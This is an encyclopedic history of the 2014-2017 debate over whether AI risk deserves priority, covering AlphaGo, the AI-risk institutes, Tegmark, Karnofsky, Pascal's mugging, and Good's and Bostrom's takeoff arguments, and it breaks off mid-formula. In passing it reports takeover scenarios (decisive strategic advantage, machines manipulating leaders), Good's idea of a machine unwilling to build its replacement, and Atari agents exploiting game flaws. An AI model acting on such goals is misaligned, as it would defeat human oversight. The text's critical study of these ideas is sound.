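# Whether AI could be the most important conversation of our time: the public debate on AI risk from 2014 to 2017

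## AI and the worry about it before 2014

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines for tasks people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or playing chess. Between 2014 and 2017, its long-term future became a subject of public debate. People disagreed about the priority claim, the view that the future of AI deserves more attention than almost any other subject. Physicists, entrepreneurs and philosophers pressed the claim in newspapers and popular books, while AI researchers took both sides. The machines they were debating did not yet exist, but one AI technique had begun to work far better than most researchers in the field had expected.

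### What AI could and could not do

For much of AI's history, programmers wrote the rules a machine was to follow. In machine learning, they instead write a program that adjusts itself using examples. To learn to label photographs, for example, the program predicts what each one shows, compares its prediction with the correct label, and changes its internal numbers slightly to make later predictions more accurate. After a million photographs, it can recognize a dog even though programmers never wrote rules describing what dogs look like.

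Deep learning is machine learning that uses a neural network with many layers of simple calculating units. Each layer turns the output of the one below into something slightly more abstract (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). With a photograph, the layers go roughly from pixels to edges to parts of objects. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, dates the core ideas to the mid-1980s. They needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than anyone had at the time, and many researchers had moved on to other methods before the hardware became powerful enough.

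It caught up in 2012, at the ImageNet challenge. Every team in this annual contest received the same 1.2 million or so labelled photographs to train a program, which then had to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. The program had five guesses per photograph and failed only if all five were wrong.

| Year | Winning entry | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
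| 2012 | SuperVision | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), and the last two come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). SuperVision was a deep network from the University of Toronto, and the second-place team that year had an error rate of 26.2%. Within a year, nearly every entrant had switched to deep networks.

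In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), a team reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first published score below the human figure of 5.1%. The human figure came from one person, who had practised on 500 images before taking the test. A second annotator, who had practised on 100, got 12.0% wrong, often because he or she had not thought of the right category among the thousand. The programs were good at telling 120 kinds of dog apart, which most people cannot do, but poor at recognising hooks and water bottles. The team said that their result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

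Elsewhere progress was patchier. Apple had sold phones with Siri, a voice assistant for short spoken requests, since 2011, the year IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Google had a driverless car, and three US states then allowed such cars on their roads, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*. Each system did only one job, and none had much grasp of what words refer to. Selman gives the example of a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A child knows at once that "it" is the table. Around 2014 Selman still listed this kind of common sense among the field's important unknowns.

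### DeepMind and AlphaGo

DeepMind was a small London company co-founded by Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and computer game designer. In December 2013, its paper *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues) described a program that learned to play old Atari video games. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and learns to favour the actions that raise the score over time. The program's neural network received only the pixels on the screen, the score, the list of possible moves and a signal when the game ended. For each screen, it estimated how many points each move would eventually bring, counting later points for less than earlier ones. The program moved at random at first, then increasingly chose the move with the highest estimate as training went on.

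The team tried seven games without changing the program's design. It did better than all earlier methods on six of them and better than an expert human player on three. That was a modest result against the human player, and a few Atari games remained difficult for years. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020. The program's generality impressed other researchers, because earlier game programs had relied on features that people designed by hand for each game, while this one started from the raw picture.

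A month later Google bought the company. AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), put the reported price at between $400 million and $500 million, for a firm with a one-page website. The sale changed expectations in two ways. It put a market price on research into general-purpose learning, at a time when, by Selman's account, Google, Facebook and Baidu were bringing more commercial money into the field than it had ever seen. DeepMind's founders also insisted that Google set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of the technology, so people who were building advanced AI evidently thought it might need oversight. It is unclear how much the board did. Three years later, The Guardian was still asking who its members were, and DeepMind would not name them.

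The second shock came from Go, a board game with far more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 by brute-force search through enormous numbers of positions, but Go has too many for that to work. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes how DeepMind's program narrowed the search with two neural networks. The policy network proposes likely moves, so the program examines only a few at each turn. The value network estimates who is ahead in a position, so the program doesn't have to play every line out to the end. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million moves from expert games until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, then had versions of it play one another thousands of times and reinforced the moves that led to wins.

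AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. From 9 to 15 March 2016 it played Lee Sedol of South Korea, the strongest player of the previous decade, and won by four games to one. Commentators first took its move 37 in the second game for a mistake, but later admired it. Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant move 78, which AlphaGo followed with an error. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) said the victory had come a decade earlier than many predicted. He had an interest in saying so, but the remark was fair. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, had guessed in 2014 that a win without a handicap might take ten years.

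AlphaGo could only play Go, so the match was no evidence that general AI was near. But it did show that experts could underestimate the pace of progress in their own field by ten years. Later versions improved even faster. One beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and that October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone, without human games. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) traces a line from the match to AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that brought him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and to programs that win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As the company's head, he is likely to present its history as a direct progression. The connection is direct at least in mathematics, since AlphaProof, one of those programs, uses learning and search methods from AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero.

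### The older worry

The fear that machines might overtake their makers is older than the computer. In 1863 a New Zealand newspaper printed a letter, signed "Cellarius", whose writer expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traces the idea from that letter through several founders of computing. In 1950 Alan Turing thought human-level machines would arrive fairly soon. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1961 of ways AI could end in catastrophe. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly become more intelligent by improving their own design. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA audience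 that superhuman intelligence was coming, and he saw little that anyone could do to prevent it.

AI researchers mostly left the subject to others until 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, later a prominent sceptic about the danger. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that members were on the whole sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. The group working on those fears proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and wanted attention to go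 to nearer problems. The panel's other groups discussed some of these, including privacy, legal liability, and criminals who might use AI to write better computer viruses.

Despite this reassurance, members agreed that research on checking the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, and some wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that someone could study how likely it was. They were calm partly because the field was progressing slowly. The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new power, whereas AI researchers in 2009 openly called their own progress a little disappointing.

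About five years later Selman, who had chaired the panel with Horvitz, reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds on that point. He attributed the change mainly to machines beginning to see and hear after more than fifty years of research. Planning and reasoning programs had always needed someone to supply them with a description of the world, which cameras and microphones could now provide. He added that the field had not predicted the advance, and he found no agreement on what to do about it.

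The public began to take notice before researchers did. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) reviewed thirty years of the *New York Times* and found that coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009, after a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. They could not say whether the story, the revival of neural networks or something else caused the increase.

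### Four institutes and three terms

Four organisations come up often in the debate. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to build a "friendly" superhuman AI itself. It took its present name in January 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005.

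Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed in 2012. Its founders were the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It studied climate change, nuclear war and biotechnology as well as AI, though some tabloids called it a centre for Terminator studies (Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). The youngest of the four institutes, the Future of Life Institute, opened near Boston in May 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark started it with Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tallinn co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and the circle around all four institutes was small, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated groups would be.

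They shared a vocabulary that included "superintelligence" and "existential risk". A superintelligence, in the sense Bostrom made standard, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. AlphaGo does not qualify because it only plays Go. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Even a war that killed half of humanity would fall outside this definition if civilisation recovered, because the loss would not be permanent.

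Value alignment, or simply alignment, means making an AI system's goals match what people want. Atari games offer a harmless example of a mismatch. Mnih and colleagues mention that some programs before DeepMind's learned to exploit flaws in the design of the games. The programmers had asked for points when they wanted good play. For years the term "alignment" rarely appeared outside the specialist literature. Nerlich, who studies how the press writes about science, admitted in June 2023 that before she began her survey she had heard of alignment only in connection with car tyres.

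### Dates, April 2014 to November 2017

- **April 2014:** Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warn against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction.
- **May 2014:** The Future of Life Institute opens.
- **July 2014:** Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **October 2014:** Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla, names AI as probably the biggest existential threat.
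- **January 2015:** After a meeting in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute releases an open letter on research priorities, and Musk gives it $10 million.
- **July 2015:** AI and robotics researchers call in an open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- **December 2015:** Musk, Peter Thiel and others announce OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
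- **January 2017:** Researchers meeting at Asilomar agree on a list of principles for AI.
- **July 2017:** Musk tells US state governors that AI is a fundamental risk to civilisation.
- **August 2017:** Tegmark publishes *Life 3.0*, and Musk joins 115 other specialists in a new appeal against autonomous weapons.
- **October 2017:** DeepMind announces AlphaGo Zero.
- **November 2017:** The Future of Life Institute and Russell release *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones.

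## What it meant to call AI the most important conversation

Calling AI the most important conversation meant comparing it with other subjects. Someone can believe that AI will change the world, or even that it might destroy it, without thinking that it deserves more attention than almost any other subject. Attention is limited, and a scientist who spends an hour on AI can't spend it on malaria or nuclear disarmament. Supporting the claim therefore requires judging how much is at stake and how soon, who is already working on the problem, and whether more work would help. Few of the people who made the claim between 2014 and 2017 addressed all of these questions at once.

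### The article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

On 15 March 2014, about thirty students, professors and others met at Max Tegmark's house near Boston to discuss what the new Future of Life Institute should do. Tegmark (2017) recalls in *Life 3.0* that they agreed biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change all deserved attention, but that the institute should first bring AI safety research into the mainstream. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, suggested a newspaper article. Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell joined Tegmark and Wilczek as authors. Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the only one of the four who worked in the field.

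The *New York Times* and many other American papers turned the article down. The Huffington Post published it in April as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* and put it at the top of its front page. In Britain, The Independent ran nearly the same text under a headline that named only Stephen Hawking, the most famous of the four writers.

The article began with *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine that was then in cinemas. It argued, for five reasons, that dismissing such machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history.

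The article argued that AI was progressing rapidly. It cited self-driving cars, the computer that won *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and predicted that the achievements of the coming decades would dwarf them. These narrow systems were poor examples. The 2012 ImageNet result, which the article didn't mention, would have been better evidence. AlphaGo's victory two years after the article appeared was stronger evidence of rapid progress than anything in it.

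Particles in a brain compute, and no law of physics forbids an arrangement of particles that computes better. Few scientists would disagree, but physics also permits a city on the floor of the Atlantic. Something possible in principle may be a century away, or nobody may ever find out how to do it.

The four said only that an intelligence explosion, an idea they took from I. J. Good, was possible. Their claim that AI should be a priority could still hold without one, because machines that overtook people slowly would still matter enormously. But an explosion would make early preparation more valuable, since it would leave little time to correct mistakes.

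The four wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can. They imagined machines that outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders and invent weapons nobody understands. The article's largest gap is that it doesn't explain why a machine would use these abilities against people. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tried to explain this three months later.

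Finally, almost nobody was working on the problem. Tegmark and his co-authors found little serious research outside MIRI and the three other institutes. Tegmark had an interest in saying this because he had co-founded one of them, but it was about right. A funder with no such stake came to much the same view after surveying the field in 2015 and 2016.

The article illustrated this neglect by imagining that a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here", yet the article said that was more or less how they were treating AI. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of hostility before preparing, because nobody would wait for such proof from the aliens. But it assumes we know that superintelligence is coming and roughly when, which the article never establishes and no one knew in 2014.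 Early work on AI also looks more worthwhile than the comparison suggests, because people decide what sort of machines to build but have no say in what the aliens are like.

The four attached no probability to any of their premises. A series of things that might happen is reason for somebody to look into them seriously. The article ends with a similarly modest request, that everyone ask what they can do now to improve the chances of a good outcome. Both are much weaker than the claim that AI is the most important conversation of our time.

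### Tegmark's conversation about the future

Tegmark went further in *Life 3.0*, published in August 2017. The title refers to the last of his three stages of life. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution shapes both their bodies and their behaviour. People are Life 2.0, because they can rewrite their own software by learning French or law, but they cannot redesign their bodies. Life 3.0 would design both, and he writes that many AI researchers think it may arrive this century. He called his first chapter "Welcome to the Most Important Conversation of Our Time", and says he came home from the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015 convinced that it was.

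Most of the questions Tegmark asks the reader are about what to want. He asks whether countries should build autonomous weapons, whether a society without jobs would be a good one if machines produced the wealth, and whether machines should replace people, live beside them or merge with them. According to his contents list, the fifth chapter covers twelve possible futures, including "Egalitarian Utopia", "Protector God", "Zookeeper" and "Self-Destruction", and ends with a section headed "What Do You Want?". In Science Focus' *Can humanity survive in the age of AI?*, he listed human survival among the questions of the conversation, but put "above all" before the question of what future to wish for.

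He explained why in an interview with his own institute, which Davey (2017) published as *Transcript*. He thought society was planning for AI like a student who came to him for career advice and could talk only about the cancer and the tractor accident she might have in twenty years. He would think she had a terrible strategy, and would want her to say where she hoped to be before discussing the pitfalls.

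The conversation about AI could not be only about avoiding disaster, as an argument at a party in July 2015 shows. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, told Elon Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk asked how Page could be sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page accused him of favouring one kind of life because it was made of carbon. Both men expected machines to become immensely capable, but they disagreed about what would count as a loss, which is a question engineering cannot answer.

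The phrase spread partly because it was broad enough for both Hawking, who feared the outcome, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looks forward to people merging with machines. Hawking's endorsement of *Life 3.0*, which appears on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page for the book, repeats almost word for word the appeal to "scientists, industrialists and generals" that closed the Huffington Post article, as quoted in *We should take Skynet seriously*. He then added that this was the most important conversation of our time. Kurzweil used the same words in his own endorsement. Penguin, the publisher, was more careful and wrote "may be" in the description on its *Life 3.0* page.

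Two other slogans from these years are easy to confuse with Tegmark's. In 2014 the four scientists wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history". That is a claim about the size of the effect, and it would be just as true if everything went well. Musk's phrase, "the biggest existential threat", which Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* quotes, compares AI with other dangers. It would be false if an engineered virus were more likely to wipe out humanity, and it could be true even if the danger from AI were small, as long as the others were smaller. Tegmark's phrase is about what people should spend their time discussing. Someone could accept it while expecting AI to turn out well, or agree with Musk about the threat but reject Tegmark's claim because they thought nobody in 2017 had anything useful to say about it.

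### Importance, urgency, neglectedness and tractability

Whether a problem deserves more attention than it gets depends on four things. Importance is how much is at stake, adjusted for how likely the problem is to occur. Urgency is how much people lose by waiting. Neglectedness is how little others are doing, and it matters because the first researcher on a problem usually achieves more than the ten-thousandth. Tractability is how much difference extra effort would make. A problem can be important and neglected and still be a bad use of time. For example, the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable and hardly anyone works on preventing it, but that is hundreds of millions of years away and there is nothing useful to do yet.

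Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, made the most careful use of such criteria in this period. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, and had published a long critique of MIRI in 2012. But in 2016 he made AI risk a priority and publicly explained why.

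Karnofsky considered AI important because it might become what he called transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines roughly as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of this happening within 20 years at 10% or more, and was much surer that it was at least 1%. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he expected AI to do more good than harm, but worried that dictators or terrorists would misuse it, or that a powerful system would pursue a badly specified goal. He didn't think a catastrophic accident was likely, but thought the stakes were high enough that the risk could still matter a great deal. He ranked job losses lower because they would probably come gradually and do less extreme damage, and because more people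 were already studying them.

Urgency affected Karnofsky's decision, though it was not one of his three official criteria. He thought a philanthropist should treat the possibility of transformative AI within twenty years as urgent, because a new research field can take decades to grow. If he had seen almost no chance of transformative AI in that period, he would still have funded the work, but at a lower priority.

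When Karnofsky assessed how neglected AI risk was, he found a handful of organisations working on it. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and few of the organisations' staff had much experience in machine learning. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander remarked on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as people had ever spent on AI risk. But neglectedness was also the criterion most likely to change. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls fearing that Bostrom's book and Musk's $10 million had persuaded everybody else at the same time as him, so that the field no longer needed his help.

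His main doubt had been whether the problem was tractable, since work on a technology that might be a century away, and might look nothing like current AI, could easily be futile. His view shifted partly because, if there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, today's methods might still be in use when it arrived. He had also come to believe that researchers could start on some of the technical problems at once, and that even failed attempts would train people for later ones. He asked 35 AI researchers and students for a conversation and spoke with 25. He found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because a few prominent researchers he suspected of scepticism had declined to talk.

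Karnofsky also changed his mind about why experts were silent. For years he had assumed that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they had good counterarguments. When Bostrom's book appeared, he waited for those arguments and thought the ones he saw were weak. He concluded that no field of experts on the question existed. That removed a reason for disbelief without providing evidence for any particular probability. Karnofsky called his own 10% highly debatable and listed the risk that he was in an echo chamber.

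The decision committed more senior staff time to AI that year than to any of the funder's other areas. The funder's largest early AI grant, $5.5 million, helped Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and its AI grants totaled about $7.5 million by the autumn, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

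This was a narrower judgement than Tegmark's. Karnofsky was deciding where one foundation's additional time and money would do the most good. He thought alarming publicity could bring clumsy regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject, and he believed some of this had already happened. Tegmark, by contrast, was recommending the future of AI as a topic of conversation at parties. The best-argued case for making AI risk a priority in these years was a case for more researchers and funding. It gave little support to the idea that everyone should be talking about AI, and some reason to be wary of it.

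### A worked example and Pascal's mugging

Advocates often combined importance and tractability into an expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. A $1 billion research programme that cut the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would save 8 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $125 each. Even the most effective health charities need a few thousand dollars to save one life. But if the chance of extinction were one in ten billion, cutting it by a tenth for the same $1 billion would save only 0.08 lives in expectation, or $12.5 billion per life.

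| | Chance of 1% | Chance of one in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 80 million | 0.8 |
| Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a tenth | 8 million | 0.08 |
| Cost per life, counting people now alive | $125 | $12.5 billion |
| Cost per life, counting 10^16 future lives instead | a hundredth of a cent | $10,000 |

With a 1% risk, the programme is a bargain even for someone who cares nothing about future generations. With the tiny risk, it is absurd unless future generations are counted, as in the last row, which makes it almost reasonable. The figure of 10^16 lives, ten million billion, is Bostrom's conservative estimate from 2013 of how many an existential catastrophe would take. Elsewhere, he arrived at 10^52 lives of a hundred years each by assuming that people will settle other solar systems and run minds on computers. With that many lives at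 stake, almost any chance of success outweighs everything else a donor could do.

Many people think that reasoning of this kind has gone wrong somewhere. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces the name to a 2007 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses. The mugger keeps raising the sum until it is so large that, by Pascal's calculations, even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest makes the deal worthwhile. Pascal trusts his calculations and hands over the wallet.

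In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) accused those who worried about AI of the same trick. He wrote that it is easy to make the sums come out right if one can invent billions of blissful future people who may exist only as software. He added that the argument flattered the people who made it, that some of them earned their salaries from it, and that GiveWell refused to endorse any of their organisations. The remark about motives doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and the appeal to GiveWell became weaker the next year, when its co-founder made AI risk a priority.

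The journalist Dylan Matthews heard the argument at a 2015 conference on effective altruism at Google. When he asked about global poverty, people told him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk mattered more, as he is quoted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021). He objected that the same logic could defend almost anything, and he thought the probabilities were made up. He saw no way to tell whether a $1,000 donation to MIRI would cut the risk by one part in 10^17, which would make it a brilliant gift, or by so much less that it would be worthless.

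Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He took Matthews's lower figure to be about 10^-66. To show how unlikely that is, he imagined a researcher who, in the second before he switches on a dangerous AI, is hit by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb, on the day of a tied presidential election, with his second winning lottery ticket in a row in his pocket. He put the probability at about 10^-65, ten times higher than Matthews's figure. Alexander argued that made-up numbers still have to be believable, and that no believable number overturns Bostrom's conclusion. He is right that 10^-66 isn't believable, but he was defending what had made Matthews suspicious, a conclusion that no believable number could overturn.

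His other, better reply was that the case for working on AI risk didn't depend on tiny probabilities. Karnofsky acknowledged that MIRI had consistently opposed arguments from tiny probabilities, but he also remembered that most of the MIRI supporters he met relied on them. Matthews met people who did so in 2015. But the case can be made without such arguments if the danger is somewhere near the first column of the table.

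Many advocates thought the probabilities were large enough to justify precautions. Karnofsky's 10% was in the range people ordinarily act on. Tegmark, writing on the website Edge, had already argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime would justify serious spending on precautions. In the 2017 interview he compared this to home insurance, which people buy even though their house has less than a 1% chance of burning down. He added that he didn't think the chance of human-level AI was particularly small. The numbers have risen since then. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety, when asked how likely extinction was within a decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%. People who expect a disaster are more likely to take a job preventing it, so their beliefs don't show how large the danger is.

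The insurance comparison has limits. An insurer pays when the house burns, but safety research might fail. Tegmark's 1% was also the chance of building human-level AI, and most such machines might be harmless, so the chance of catastrophe must be lower. In *Life 3.0*, he uses the comparison to support only a modest investment in research, which is a weaker claim than calling AI the most important conversation of our time.

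A single donor who gives $1,000 can have only a minute effect on the world's fate. In the example above, $1,000 is a millionth of the programme's budget and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That sounds Pascalian, but in a world of 8 billion people it still saves 8 lives in expectation. The number is tiny because the donation is a small share of a large effort against a sizeable risk, much as a single vote is a small share of an election. Lewis (2022) similarly argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred isn't a Pascal's mugging, and that a risk ten or a hundred times smaller is less pressing, but people can't dismiss it out of hand.

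The last row of the table has a different weakness. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, argues that estimates like Bostrom's inflate the value of reducing existential risk. One problem is that humanity would have to survive not only AI but every later danger too. If every century carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity could expect about ten more centuries, far too few for 10^16 lives. Anyone whose case depends on the distant future therefore has to assume that the dangers will largely stop after AI, an assumption that isn't needed when counting only people now alive.

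### The rival claims of climate change and nuclear war

Evans thought the world faced "many other more pressing and more probable risks", though he didn't name any. The two obvious candidates were climate change and nuclear war.

Tegmark compared AI with other problems in a footnote. He wrote that climate change might wreak havoc in fifty to two hundred years, while many experts expected AI to have a greater impact within decades, perhaps including new tools against climate change. He also wrote that the rise of AI "will have greater overall impact" than wars, terrorism, unemployment or poverty. That certainty is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, where he called it a myth that anyone knows superhuman AI is coming this century. His dates for climate change were also too late, since warmer seas had already killed much of the coral on the Great Barrier Reef by 2017.

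In the footnote, he mentions only urgency and impact. Neglectedness would have helped his case, since climate change had thousands of researchers and, from 2015, the Paris Agreement, while AI risk had nothing comparable. But tractability would have hurt it, because people knew that the main way to address climate change was to burn less coal, oil and gas, and nobody could name an equivalent for superintelligence.

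Nuclear war was harder to rank below AI, because the case for worrying about it didn't depend on predicting inventions. The weapons existed, and a handful of leaders could launch them within minutes. An advocate could still put AI first by arguing that most nuclear wars would fall short of an existential catastrophe, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody alive. That argument carries far more weight with people who care most about future generations than with those who think mainly of the billions a war would kill. Karnofsky's reason was that he could think of no other development that was as likely to transform the world on a similar timescale and had such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes. Nuclear weapons have no potential benefit comparable to ending disease. AI's wider range of outcomes is a good reason to care about how it turns out, but doesn't make it a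 greater danger than nuclear war.

Expected-value calculations alone cannot rank AI above other threats to human survival, because they support work on all of them. Alexander noted that anyone who found AI too improbable to worry about would still have to consider asteroids, whose odds astronomers can calculate. People who ranked AI first had to show that it was more likely, closer or more neglected than the other threats, and in 2017 only the neglect was easy to check.

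## Whether machines could far surpass people, and how fast

AI can be a greater danger than nuclear war only if machines can become far more capable than people, and how quickly they do so also matters. The four scientists covered both points in a few sentences in 2014. Nick Bostrom gave them several chapters of *Superintelligence*, building on an argument that was then almost fifty years old.

### Good's argument

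I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set the argument out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
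4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control.

The argument is sound as far as step 3, but it starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything and gives no reason to think anyone can build one. Step 4 also depends on how much better each new machine is. If the first redesign brings a 10% improvement, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% better than the original. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink like this, and Good simply assumed them.

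He had noticed a different difficulty in 1962, that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Bostrom's routes and speeds

Bostrom's book describes five routes to superintelligence. Programmers might write an AI. Engineers might scan a human brain in fine detail and run a copy of it on a computer. Parents might select embryos for intelligence, generation after generation. Surgeons might connect brains to computers, or better networks might make whole organisations cleverer. Bostrom thought people should be more confident that somebody will reach superintelligence because there are several routes. He expected AI, or possibly brain copying, to succeed first, and thought the biological methods would mostly produce cleverer scientists who would then speed up work on the other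 routes.

He expected machines that matched people to go on to far surpass them, mostly because of advantages in hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor in 2014 ran through about two billion cycles. The skull limits the size of a brain, while a computer can be as large as a warehouse. Software is also easy to copy, so a company with one excellent artificial engineer could have a thousand the same day. He also borrowed Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein looks vast to us but may be small on any scale that includes other possible minds. If so, a steadily improving machine might spend very little time at the human level.

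Bostrom distinguished three speeds for the transition from human-level machines to superintelligence.

| Transition | How long it takes | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Set up new institutions, negotiate treaties, test several approaches |
| Moderate | Months or years | Improvise with the institutions they have |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they had already prepared |

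Bostrom considered the slow transition the least likely. The speed also affects who ends up in charge. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to dominate the world completely. If the transition takes a week, a project with a six-month lead has a superintelligence before its rivals have even a human-level machine. If the transition takes thirty years, the same lead matters little, because the rivals reach each stage only half a year later. What a superintelligence would do with such an advantage depends on its goals, which Bostrom discussed separately.

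Reviewers mostly took the book seriously but were unsure what to make of it. The Economist complained that much of it was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but thought the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking. The Financial Times found the prose opaque in places but the case for starting early convincing. The Guardian's reviewer recalled that similar expectations had come to nothing in the 1960s, but advised against dismissing the possibility. None of them said much about the book's formula, the part that bears most directly on speed.

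### The takeoff formula

Bostrom wrote that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. O, optimization power, is the skilled effort put into improving the system. It includes the work of its own programmers, of everyone else whose chips and ideas they use, and any work the system does on itself. R, recalcitrance, is how hard further improvement is. If R doubles, the same effort produces half the gain.

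At first people supply nearly all the effort. The system supplies more as it becomes more capable, and Bostrom called the point where it supplies most of the effort the crossover. After that, every gain in intelligence also increases the effort available for the next gain, and what happens depends on R. Suppose the system supplies all the effort, so that O equals I in suitable units, and starts with an intelligence of 1.

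If recalcitrance stays constant at 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = I. The solution is exponential growth, so every doubling takes the same time.

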